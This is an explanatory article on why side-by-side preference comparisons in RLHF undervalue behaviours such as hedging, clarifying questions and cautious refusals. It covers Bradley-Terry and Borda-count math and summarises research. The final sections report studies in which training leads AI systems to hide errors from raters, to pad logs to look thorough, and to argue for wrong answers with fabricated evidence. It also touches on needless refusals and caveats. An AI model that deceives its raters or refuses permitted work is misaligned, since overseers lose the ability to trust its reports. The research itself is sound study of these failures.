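# AI behaviors that are better on average but lose most side-by-side comparisons

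## What does it mean to win on average and lose most comparisons?

Companies train chat assistants partly on pairwise comparisons. A rater reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like the winner. This works well when the replies that win most often also do the most good, but comparisons only count how often a reply is better, not how much better it is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the problem with two models and three prompts. One model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The other has nicer spelling and style on the remaining two prompts, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is the better choice because its one improvement is worth far more than the other two combined.

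Some habits of a good assistant, such as admitting doubt, are also slightly worse for the user in most conversations and much better in a few. Such a habit can be undervalued, meaning that it loses most comparisons with the alternative even though its average value is higher. Average value here is the benefit over all the cases where the model uses the habit, weighted by size and frequency.

### From a choice to a training signal

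A language model starts out predicting text, and developers then fine-tune it into an assistant. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, people rank possible replies. Developers then combine the rankings where several people judged the same reply. Next, a reward model learns from the rankings to score any reply. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring replies.

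Meta's Llama 2 is old, but its developers documented its training in unusual detail. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to write a prompt and choose between two replies from different variants of the model. They collected about 1.4 million comparisons and trained two reward models on them, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They first used the reward models' scores for rejection sampling (generating several replies and training on the one with the top score) and later also for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

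The step from choices to scores usually runs through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If replies $A$ and $B$ have scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the probability that a rater prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r(A) - r(B).$$

Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Two replies that each win half the time against each other get equal scores. A reply that wins 90% of the time against another scores $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ points higher. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out that the formula gives the probability that one reply is preferred to another, not how strongly it is preferred.

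Optimization comes next. In the usual setup, which *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) states formally, the language model maximizes its expected score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. It takes the quantity

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

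as the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. DPO then fits these scores to the preference pairs under the same Bradley-Terry formula, so whatever the choices leave out is missing here too.

Some of the raters are models. For *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centered models, the developers assembled more than 200,000 preference pairs and had a frontier language model judge the replies and supply the preferred one. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia used a language model trained on human preference data to compare every pair of replies sampled for a prompt. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix of methods. A reward model scores writing samples, people annotate pairs for instruction-following, and for unsafe requests the developers label a refusal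 as the preferred reply without having a rater choose it.

Frontier models are still trained partly on comparisons. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that developers use comparisons when there is no right answer to check against. Some datasets record how strongly one reply is preferred. Touvron and colleagues used a four-level scale from "negligibly better" to "significantly better", and one of the datasets behind *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) scores each pair from –3 to 3. But Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces such scales to a chosen and a rejected reply before training.

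### Four behaviors with uneven payoffs

A hedge is wording that marks a statement as uncertain, such as "I think". OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A user asks for the MD5 hash of "hello", a fixed string of 32 characters that a program computes from the text. If the model gives the correct string but opens with "If I remember correctly", OpenAI counts the hedge as a minor flaw. If the user asks about a different word, whose hash the model has not memorized, OpenAI counts a wrong string as a violation even with a hedge, and as a worse violation without one.

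An assistant that flags uncertainty tells the reader what might be wrong. For example, when asked for a poem in which every line has exactly 9 or 13 syllables, it writes the poem and adds that the user may want to double-check the count.

A clarifying question delays the answer to improve it. When someone wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, OpenAI prefers a reply that asks whether the card should be romantic or funny and whether there are memories to include over one that provides a finished, generic card.

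Cautious refusals have the most lopsided outcomes of the four. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the best single way to respond to all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use the help to harm others. So the model refuses a vaccine researcher who asks for help that could also produce a bioweapon, even though the request is probably legitimate. If asked to compare the refusal with a full answer, the researcher would presumably pick the answer.

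### The hedge in numbers

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. A hedge therefore hurts when the answer is right and helps when it is wrong. The ranking can't settle whether to hedge, because that depends on the size of each step and on how often the answer is wrong. (OpenAI adds that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty.)

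So let's put sizes on the steps. The numbers that follow are illustrative and don't come from any measurement. An assistant is right 90% of the time and can't tell in advance which of its answers are the wrong ones. It can give each answer plainly or with a hedge. When the answer is right, the hedge costs the reader 1 unit, say the time for a needless check. When the answer is wrong, the hedge saves 20 units, because the reader checks before acting on it. The average value of hedging, relative to answering plainly, is

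$$0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 20 = +1.1 \text{ units per question.}$$

Over 1,000 questions the hedge wastes 900 units and saves 2,000.

Suppose raters compare the two versions, know whether each answer is right, and always pick the version that served the reader better. The plain version wins 900 comparisons and the hedged version wins 100. A Bradley-Terry reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones will score the hedged version about 2.2 points lower, and training to maximize that score will remove the hedge. Readers end up 1.1 units per question worse off, even though every vote was correct.

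How far does this depend on the 90%? Let $p$ be the share of answers that are wrong. The average value of the hedge is

$$V(p) = 20p - (1 - p) = 21p - 1,$$

which is zero at $p = 1/21$, or about 4.8%. Above that error rate the assistant should hedge. But the hedge wins a comparison only when the answer is wrong, so its win rate is just $p$, and it wins most comparisons only if $p$ is above 50%. For every error rate between 4.8% and 50%, comparisons get the sign wrong.

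| Share of answers that are wrong | Average value of the hedge | Win rate of the hedge | Bradley-Terry score of the hedge, relative to the plain answer | Do comparisons favor the better option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | –0.6 | 2% | –3.9 | Yes (plain) |
| 4.8% | 0 | 4.8% | –3.0 | Break-even |
| 10% | +1.1 | 10% | –2.2 | No |
| 30% | +5.3 | 30% | –0.8 | No |
| 49% | +9.3 | 49% | –0.04 | No |
| 60% | +11.6 | 60% | +0.4 | Yes (hedged) |

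If a hedge loses $c$ units when the answer is right and saves $s$ units when it is wrong, it breaks even at an error rate of $c/(c+s)$. Majority choice always puts the threshold at one half, which is correct only if $c = s$. A hedge that lost 1 unit and saved only half a unit would break even at 67%, so at error rates between 50% and 67% it would win most comparisons while doing harm on average. Majority choice in this model is therefore biased against whichever option has the rarer and larger payoff. For hedges, questions and refusals, that is often, but not always, the cautious option.

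The example simplifies in two ways. First, a real reward model can probably tell some hard questions from easy ones. Each group of questions then has its own error rate and its own row in the table, and the trained assistant hedges only where it is more likely wrong than right, although it should hedge wherever its chance of being wrong is above one in 21. Second, real raters are noisy. Suppose each choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the units above as the scores. The hedge then wins 27% of the comparisons where the answer is right and practically all of those where it is wrong, which makes 34% overall at a 10% error rate. The range of error rates where comparisons mislead shrinks to between 4.8% and about 32%. With noise, the choices depend slightly on the size of the difference between replies, but no reply can win more than 100% of the time, so most of the 20 units still have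 no effect.

### Where the gap can come from

The hedging example has one cause built into it, and there are others. A behavior can lose most comparisons despite a higher average value for any of these reasons:

- The size of the benefit goes unrecorded, so that a saving of 20 units and a cost of 1 unit each count as one win.
- Users differ in ways the reward model cannot see, as in a case from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, where a college-admissions chatbot learns to say less about grants for low-income students because most of its raters have high incomes.
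- The benefit comes later, as it does with a clarifying question, which pays off only once the user has replied.
- The rater cannot check the answer, so a confident mistake looks like a confident right answer and beats the hedged version of itself.
- The benefit goes to people outside the conversation, as with a refusal that protects a third party, or depends on consistent use, as with the trust that Askell and colleagues say a few incidents of dishonesty could destroy.

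Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. In the hedging example, the hidden context is whether the answer is right.

These causes need different fixes. In the example above, where raters know the truth, asking them how much better the winner is would show that the hedge is better on average. It wouldn't help if raters mistook a wrong answer for a right one, because they would sincerely report that the plain version is better by 1 unit. And a researcher annoyed by a refusal may accurately report their own loss but not the benefit to the people the refusal protects.

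A behavior that loses comparisons may simply be worse. Showing that it is undervalued requires an estimate of its average value as well as its win rate, and for much cautious behavior that estimate would be negative. Askell and colleagues list needless refusals, unnecessary caveats and too many clarifying questions on simple tasks among the things that make Claude "more annoying and less useful". They also want Claude to say which common household chemicals are dangerous to combine, since most of the 1,000 imagined users are curious or asking for safety reasons and the few with bad intentions gain little. OpenAI wants the assistant to ask a question before writing the Valentine's card, but not when a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. There the assistant should assume the user means the city in New York, answer, and mention the assumption. In the first row of the table, where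 2% of answers are wrong, the hedge loses 98% of its comparisons and is also worse on average.

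## Why do comparisons hide how much better an answer is?

The hedge in the example above saves the reader 20 units whenever the answer is wrong, but it wins only 10% of comparisons. Its score relative to the plain answer depends on that win rate alone:

$$r(\text{hedged}) - r(\text{plain}) = \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} = \ln\frac{1}{9} \approx -2.2.$$

This calculation doesn't use the 20 units. Raters who pick the better version would cast the same votes whether the hedge saved 2 units or 2,000, so the gap would be the same.

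### From a score gap to a share of replies

The penalty for drift in the reinforcement learning step is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of replies has moved from the starting model's. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for the model that training arrives at if it optimizes perfectly. With $\beta$ as the weight of the penalty, it is

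$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Each reply's new share is proportional to its starting share times $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model hedges in half of its replies. At $\beta = 1$, the odds of hedging become 1 to 9, so the share of hedged replies falls to 10%. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 doubles the score gap in the exponent, so the odds become 1 to 81 and the share falls to 1.2%.

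| Where the score comes from | Score of the hedge, relative to the plain answer | Share of hedged replies at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes by raters who always pick the better version | –2.2 | 10% | 1.2% |
| Votes by noisy raters, who pick the hedge 34% of the time | –0.65 | 34% | 21% |
| The average value itself | +1.1 | 75% | 90% |

A weaker penalty helps in the last row and hurts in the other two. With the top row's scores, readers' benefit from hedging drops from 0.55 units per question before training to 0.11 at $\beta = 1$ and about 0.01 at $\beta = 0.5$.

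### What the scores rank

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns when hidden context influences the votes. Take a set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible replies to one prompt, and let $p(a,b)$ be the probability that $a$ beats $b$, averaged over the hidden context. The Borda count of a reply is

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

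where a reply ties with itself. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the voting rule behind it in the 18th century. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give every reply any score. Under those conditions, $a$ gets a higher score than $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count.

The proof is short in the version that Halpern and colleagues give. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which works out to

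$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

The left side is the reply's actual average win rate, and the right side is the average win rate that the scores predict. The right side increases with $r(a)$, and every reply is compared against the same opponents, so ranking replies by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. In the hedging example, the Borda counts are 0.3 for the hedged version and 0.7 for the plain one.

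Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the result with their college-admissions chatbot. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% of users have high incomes and slightly prefer other content, the grant information wins 20% of comparisons and scores $\ln(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.4$ relative to that content. Its average value is still higher if a low-income student gains more than four times what a high-income student loses, which seems likely when the gain is finding out how to pay for college. If the company instead collected numerical ratings and fitted scores to them by least squares, the scores would converge to the average value.

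In practice even the 20% may disappear. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce several people's votes on a pair to the majority choice before fitting the reward model. The grant information would then lose every recorded comparison. With majority labels, the scores follow the Copeland rule instead of Borda count, so replies are ranked by how many majority contests they win.

### When votes and averages agree

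A reply's value in a particular case can differ from that reply's average. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if these deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every reply, and a mild technical condition holds, preference learning ranks replies by average value. This covers a lot of ordinary disagreement, such as raters who each misjudge every reply by a random amount.

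Side-by-side votes favor the reply with the higher average value when the values of both replies vary around their averages in the same way. The difference between their values is then spread symmetrically around the difference between their averages, so the median difference equals the mean difference. If raters always pick the better reply, the majority vote shows the sign of the median difference, which is also the sign of the mean difference.

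Hedging breaks the condition. Suppose a plain answer does the reader 25 units of harm when it is wrong and none when it is right, while a hedged answer does 5 units when wrong and 1 when right. The plain answer's value then varies by 25 units between the two cases and the hedged answer's by only 4, because hedging is meant to reduce that variation. If the answer is right 90% of the time, the hedged version is 1 unit worse than the plain one in 90% of cases and 20 units better in the other 10%. The median difference is –1 and the mean is +1.1. The differences are skewed in this way for any behavior that is usually a little worse but occasionally much better.

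Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the mean from the votes. In their counterexample, one reply is always worth 0 and another's value depends on a coin flip. In one world the second reply is worth 3 or –1, for an average of +1. In another it is worth 1 or –3, for an average of –1. It wins half the comparisons in both worlds, so an algorithm receives the same data and must output the same ranking, which is wrong in one of them. The same problem arises with the hedge. If it saved 5 units instead of 20, its average value would be –0.4, but it would still win 10% of comparisons.

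The raters in these examples never err, but the problem remains when they do. Halpern and colleagues point out that unless the probability of choosing a reply is a linear function of the difference in value, two populations can produce identical win rates but differ in average value. The Bradley-Terry curve isn't linear, so the problem applies to it too.

Another identity in the paper expresses a reply's Borda count as the fraction of replies it beats on value in each hidden context, with ties counting half, averaged over contexts. Borda count therefore averages ranks instead of the values that expected utility averages. If values are roughly normally distributed, a reply's rank changes quickly with its value in the middle of the range and barely at the ends, so very good and very bad outcomes count for too little.

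Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation. Each option was a number $x$ between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were always worth $x$, and options from 0.8 up were worth either $2x$ or nothing, with equal probability. Every option was therefore worth $x$ on average, but the learned scores closely followed Borda count. By their formula, a safe option at 0.79 has a Borda count of 0.89, while a gamble at 0.9 has a count of only 0.5. This example penalizes a gamble, so the bias doesn't always run against caution. The researchers also see a case for giving extreme values less weight, since a system that caters to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

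"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" reports a related effect in a real preference dataset. Half of its labels reward helpful replies and half reward harmless ones, but the reward model isn't told which standard applied to a pair. The paper tests reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 4% of the prompts, compared with 25% for a model trained on all the labels. As a remedy, the paper proposes distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number.

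### The other replies in the pool

Borda count depends on which other replies raters see. With three replies, the ranking can be wrong even if the majority is right about every pair. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a risky reply is worth 10 in 60% of cases and 0 otherwise, a steady reply is worth 3 in 90% of cases and 1 otherwise, and a mediocre reply is always worth 2. Their averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. The risky reply beats each of the others 60% of the time, but the steady reply beats the mediocre one 90% of the time. This raises the steady reply's Borda count to 0.60, above the risky reply's 0.57.

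The same effect can rescue a hedge. Consider a question about medication, where the model sometimes answers plainly, sometimes hedges and sometimes refuses. As before, the hedged answer beats the plain one 10% of the time. The plain answer beats a refusal 90% of the time, losing only when it is wrong. The hedged answer beats a refusal 95% of the time, because some readers would rather have a wrong answer with a warning than no answer. If the pool contains $n$ equivalent refusals, the hedge has the higher Borda count when

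$$0.1 + 0.95n > 0.9 + 0.9n, \qquad \text{that is, when } n > 16.$$

With 16 refusals the two answers tie, and with 17 the hedge ranks first. Nobody's opinion of the hedge has changed.

The reward model can't learn that the plain answer beats the hedge without getting at least one of their win rates against refusals wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 90% win rate against refusals puts the plain answer 2.2 points above them, and a 95% win rate puts the hedge 2.9 points above them. With those scores, the hedge should beat the plain answer about 68% of the time, but it wins only 10%. No set of scores fits all three win rates, so the fit favors the pairs that come up most often.

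A pool with 17 refusals for every plain answer is unusual, but near-duplicates are common because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to replies that resemble many others. If the 17 refusals counted as one, the plain answer would rank first again. The correction makes the ranking less arbitrary but doesn't bring it closer to a ranking by average value.

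Duplicates do more damage when raters choose among more than two replies. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on choices among one reply from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. It scored the GPT-3.5 replies higher even though a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's. For example, suppose 70% prefer the GPT-4 style and split their choices evenly among its three replies. Each of those gets about 23% of the choices, and the single GPT-3.5 reply gets 30%. Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced in the usual setup, where raters compare two replies. For hedges, then, the effect of which replies are in the pool is probably a smaller problem than comparisons not recording how much better a reply is.

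### Trade-offs between prompts

The problems so far arise because the reward model lacks information. Whitfill and Slocum prove an impossibility result that holds even when there is no hidden context and raters agree.

Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to a medical question, and Model B writes the better birthday poem. Two developers agree on both judgments, but one cares mostly about medicine and prefers Model A overall, while the other cares mostly about poems and prefers Model B. If each developer compares replies prompt by prompt, they produce identical datasets, no matter how many comparisons they make. An algorithm that has to pick A or B from such a dataset will pick the same model for both developers, so one of them will get the model they like less.

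The important assumption is that A and B are the only choices. If training could also produce a model with A's medical answer and B's poem, comparisons would be enough to find it, because it would win or tie on every prompt. So the theorem matters to the extent that a model can't improve on every prompt at once. Whitfill and Slocum give two reasons this might be the case. A network of fixed size can represent only some combinations of behaviors, and the KL penalty keeps the model close to where it started.

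They also looked for such trade-offs in an actual DPO run by tracking the loss on 100 held-out preference pairs. The overall loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began. Training therefore made some replies worse by its own measure while making others better. These trade-offs may have been avoidable, since a longer run or a larger model might have improved the replies to those prompts too.

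Whitfill and Slocum argue that the percentage of raters who prefer a reply doesn't show how much better it is. Nearly everyone would prefer a reply without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone would prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry formula treats the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, which is too few to estimate a percentage.

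Even if raters followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, large gaps would be very hard to measure. On the score scale from the hedging example, raters would pick the worse of two replies about once in 22,000 comparisons if the gap were 10 units, and about once in 485 million if it were 20. Telling the two gaps apart would require enough comparisons to see those rare mistakes. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove more generally that the worst-case error in the estimated scores grows without bound as the range of possible scores grows.

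Limited capacity can also affect the reward model. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two replies in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on the right order. The same few weights have to fit all the comparisons, so fitting the rest better may mean getting a unanimous pair wrong.

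### What the assistant can tell apart

Comparisons still teach an assistant to hedge on any group of questions that both it and the reward model can recognize, if more than half of the answers in that group are wrong. The table applies this to 1,000 questions with 100 wrong answers, split into hypothetical groups. It uses the same penalties as before and assumes that raters always pick the better version.

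| What the assistant and the reward model can recognize | Best policy | Value of the best policy | Value of the policy that comparisons favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every question looks 10% likely to go wrong | Hedge always | +1,100 | 0 (never hedge) |
| 300 harder questions with 75 wrong answers | Hedge on the 300 | +1,275 | 0 (never hedge) |
| 150 harder questions with 90 wrong answers | Hedge on the 150 | +1,740 | +1,740 (hedge on the 150) |
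| Exactly which 100 answers are wrong | Hedge on the 100 | +2,000 | +2,000 (hedge on the 100) |

In the bottom two rows, comparisons produce selective hedging, which is better than hedging on everything. Comparisons lead to a worse result in the top two rows, the second of which is probably more realistic. In that row, the assistant knows that some questions are harder, and it gets a quarter of them wrong. Hedging on those questions is clearly worthwhile, but a hedged answer still loses 75% of its comparisons.

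Giving the reward model more information doesn't fix this unless the assistant has the information too. A reward model that can look up the correct answers scores the plain version higher when the answer is right and the hedged version higher when it is wrong. Because raters are unanimous in both cases, it learns the same gap of $g$ points for each. An assistant that can't tell the two kinds of question apart must treat them alike, so answering plainly scores $0.9g - 0.1g = 0.8g$ more on average than hedging. This is the trade-off in Whitfill and Slocum's proof, with right and wrong answers in place of poems and medicine.

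### How large can the loss be?

An algorithm that sometimes picks the wrong reply might still do well enough on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use a quantity called distortion to measure how far the average falls short. It is the best average utility any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained model, in the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 2 means that users could be getting twice as much value.

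In their setup, each user assigns every reply a utility between 0 and 1 and then compares replies with Bradley-Terry noise. A parameter $\eta$ (the notation of Halpern and colleagues) sets how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many possible replies. That is about 1.1 for $\eta = 1$, 2.5 for $\eta = 5$ and 10 for $\eta = 20$.

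The proof uses a population much like the readers of hedged answers. A small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special reply and nothing from the rest. Everyone else gets nothing from the special reply and a tiny utility from each of the others. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that every pair of replies splits the vote evenly. When $\eta$ is large, the special reply has by far the highest average utility, but the votes don't distinguish it from the others, so a method that relies on them can only pick a reply at random.

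RLHF without a KL penalty does somewhat worse than this limit. Its guaranteed distortion is at least about $\eta$ for large $\eta$ and at most on the order of $\eta^2$. With the penalty, the distortion can be exponential in $\eta$. In the example behind that result, nearly all comparisons are between one of two replies and a third that the starting model almost never writes. The reward model fits these comparisons well but ranks the first two replies in the wrong order. The penalty effectively rules out the third reply, so the trained model has to choose between the other two and picks the worse one.

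A different method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the penalty. It uses no scores and trains the model to do as well as it can in comparisons with its strongest opponent. But when one reply wins a majority against every other and there is no penalty, Nash learning always gives that reply, which in the hedging example is the plain answer rather than the hedge.

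Haghtalab also coauthored a 2026 response that is more favorable to RLHF. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyze RLHF with reward clipping, which caps the scores, and trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the replies people compare and those the starting model writes. In a representative case, the distortion is about $\eta B$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. If the distributions match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, a case Gölz and colleagues had left open.

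This is a good reason to compare replies sampled from the model that is about to be trained, but a weaker reason to use comparisons at all. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the trained model as nearly as useful on average as the best possible one, but the theorem's guarantee gets worse in proportion to $\eta$. No method can guarantee much better from comparisons, and when preferences are sharp, the trained model may be far less useful on average than the best one.

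A trained model can also have low distortion and still pick the worse reply. On a scale where a plain wrong answer is worth 0 and a plain right answer 25, the hedged answers in the hedging example are worth 20 when wrong and 24 when right. Always hedging averages 23.6 and never hedging averages 22.5, so a model that never hedges has a distortion of only 1.05. It does very well by this measure because most of the value comes from answering questions correctly, and the hedge adds only a little. Readers still lose 20 units every time they act on a wrong answer that came without a warning.

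### The case for comparisons

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the right thing to measure if comparisons are the data. They ask what a measure of model quality would have to look like to respect such data. It should give a reply a higher value the more likely people are to prefer it to its opponent. It should also weight prompts, replies and opponents by how often they occur. They prove that the only measures with both properties are forms of win rate:

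$$\text{average over prompts, replies and opponents of } h\big(P(\text{reply beats opponent})\big),$$

where $h$ is any increasing function. The average score from a reward model qualifies only if people's choices really follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

The proof is compatible with the impossibility results. If the data don't show how much better one answer is than another, a measure that relies on the data alone can't show it either. The function $h$ can stretch some differences in probability and shrink others, but this doesn't help the hedge. The hedge's probability of beating the plain answer is 0 on the 90% of prompts with right answers and 1 on the rest, so for any finite increasing $h$ it scores $0.9h(0) + 0.1h(1)$, which is always less than the plain answer's $0.9h(1) + 0.1h(0)$. Zhang and Ranganath's argument is best read as a warning that measuring average value requires another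 source of information or an assumption.

They also report that the choice of objective mattered less in their experiments than how well the optimization worked. Methods that directly optimize win rate have theoretical advantages over DPO but did worse in practice than the theory suggests. A developer might therefore gain little from a better objective if it is harder to optimize.

A more practical defense of comparisons is that people compare more accurately than they score. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In each experiment, they randomly assigned 100 participants either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure both groups' errors the same way. People who directly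 compared distances between cities got 17% wrong, against 46% for those who estimated each distance. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 6% and 18%. Direct comparison had a lower error rate and took less time in all seven tasks.

The lower noise of comparisons doesn't always make up for the information they lose. In three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues used the answers of five people at a time to estimate the actual quantities. Comparisons gave the smaller squared error for distances (0.17 against 0.33) and for the pitch of piano notes (0.44 against 0.51), but numbers were very slightly better for counting spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of answer were about equally noisy. They recommend first trying both methods on a few items with known answers. The 2015 paper supports this advice. It finds that as data accumulate, the errors of both methods shrink at the same rate,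 up to constant factors, so which method is better depends on the noise in a single answer.

Anyone who asks raters for amounts, as Whitfill and Slocum do by asking what an improvement would be worth in money, has to deal with this extra noise. But errors in estimating the distance between two cities tend to cancel as more people answer, because the distance is the same for every participant. A hedge, however, really is worse for the reader in nine cases out of ten, so collecting more comparisons would only bring its measured win rate closer to 10%.

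## What does a single side-by-side judgment leave out?

The hedge's 10% win rate depends on raters knowing which answers are wrong. If they notice only 30% of the errors and assume that every other answer is right, the hedge wins only 3% of comparisons, and its Bradley-Terry score relative to the plain answer falls from –2.2 to –3.5. If asked how much better the winner is, these raters would report that the hedge is 20 units better in 3% of cases and 1 unit worse in the other 97%. Their ratings of the hedge would average –0.37 units instead of +1.1.

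| Share of errors that raters notice | Win rate of the hedge | Average benefit of the hedge that raters would report |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | +1.10 |
| 50% | 5% | +0.05 |
| 30% | 3% | –0.37 |
| 10% | 1% | –0.79 |

Reported amounts get the sign right only if raters notice more than about 48% of the errors.

### What the rater believes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only part of what an AI system did. The rater forms a belief about the rest and chooses by expected value under that belief, with Bradley-Terry noise. In the main example, an AI agent installs software and can run commands with their error messages hidden from the log the rater reads. When the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the installation failed or the agent never tried it. A rater who rarely suspects hidden errors will prefer that log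 to one that shows an error, so the agent learns in training to hide errors.

In the hedging example, a rater should prefer the hedge whenever they think the answer is more than 4.8% likely to be wrong. A rater who can't check anything but knows that one answer in ten is wrong would therefore pick the hedge every time, which leads to a better outcome than judgments from raters who know the truth. Lang and colleagues argue more generally that a rater who knew exactly how the model behaves, and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, would give correct feedback without observing anything, though they call this case unrealistic. Problems arise when raters trust the answers more, or less, than they should.

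Too much trust leads to what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, in which the model looks better to raters than the best possible model would, and raters overestimate it by more. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, and dropping the hedge fits it. On the earlier scale (25 units for a plain right answer and 0 for a plain wrong one, 24 and 20 with a hedge), if raters think every answer is right, dropping the hedge raises the assistant's apparent value from 24 to 25 while its actual value falls from 23.6 to 22.5. These raters overestimate the hedged version by 0.4 units on average and the plain version by 2.5.

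Too little trust can lead to overjustification, where the model gives up some real value so that raters won't underestimate its work. In a second installation example, the agent produces a long log that the user doesn't want, because a suspicious rater would assume from a short one that the agent had skipped a step. Distrustful raters might similarly reward caveats that no reader needs. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened determines what the rater sees, and RLHF produces a policy that isn't optimal, that policy must show deceptive inflation or overjustification relative to an optimal policy that RLHF rejects. They extend the argument to DPO.

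They also tried giving the reward model a correct account of the rater's beliefs. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behavior, while the corrected version found it in three. In the fourth, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how the user values each of those two outcomes.

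### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with human judges. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and a coding model of similar size to write programs. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on human judgments of such arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For the programs, the reward stood in for human judgment by checking whether a program passed two simple tests. The judges saw one output at a time, with 35 readers given three minutes for each answer and 10 students given ten minutes for each program.

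| Task and reward | Change in human approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. After training, the question-answering model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and fabricated more convincing evidence.

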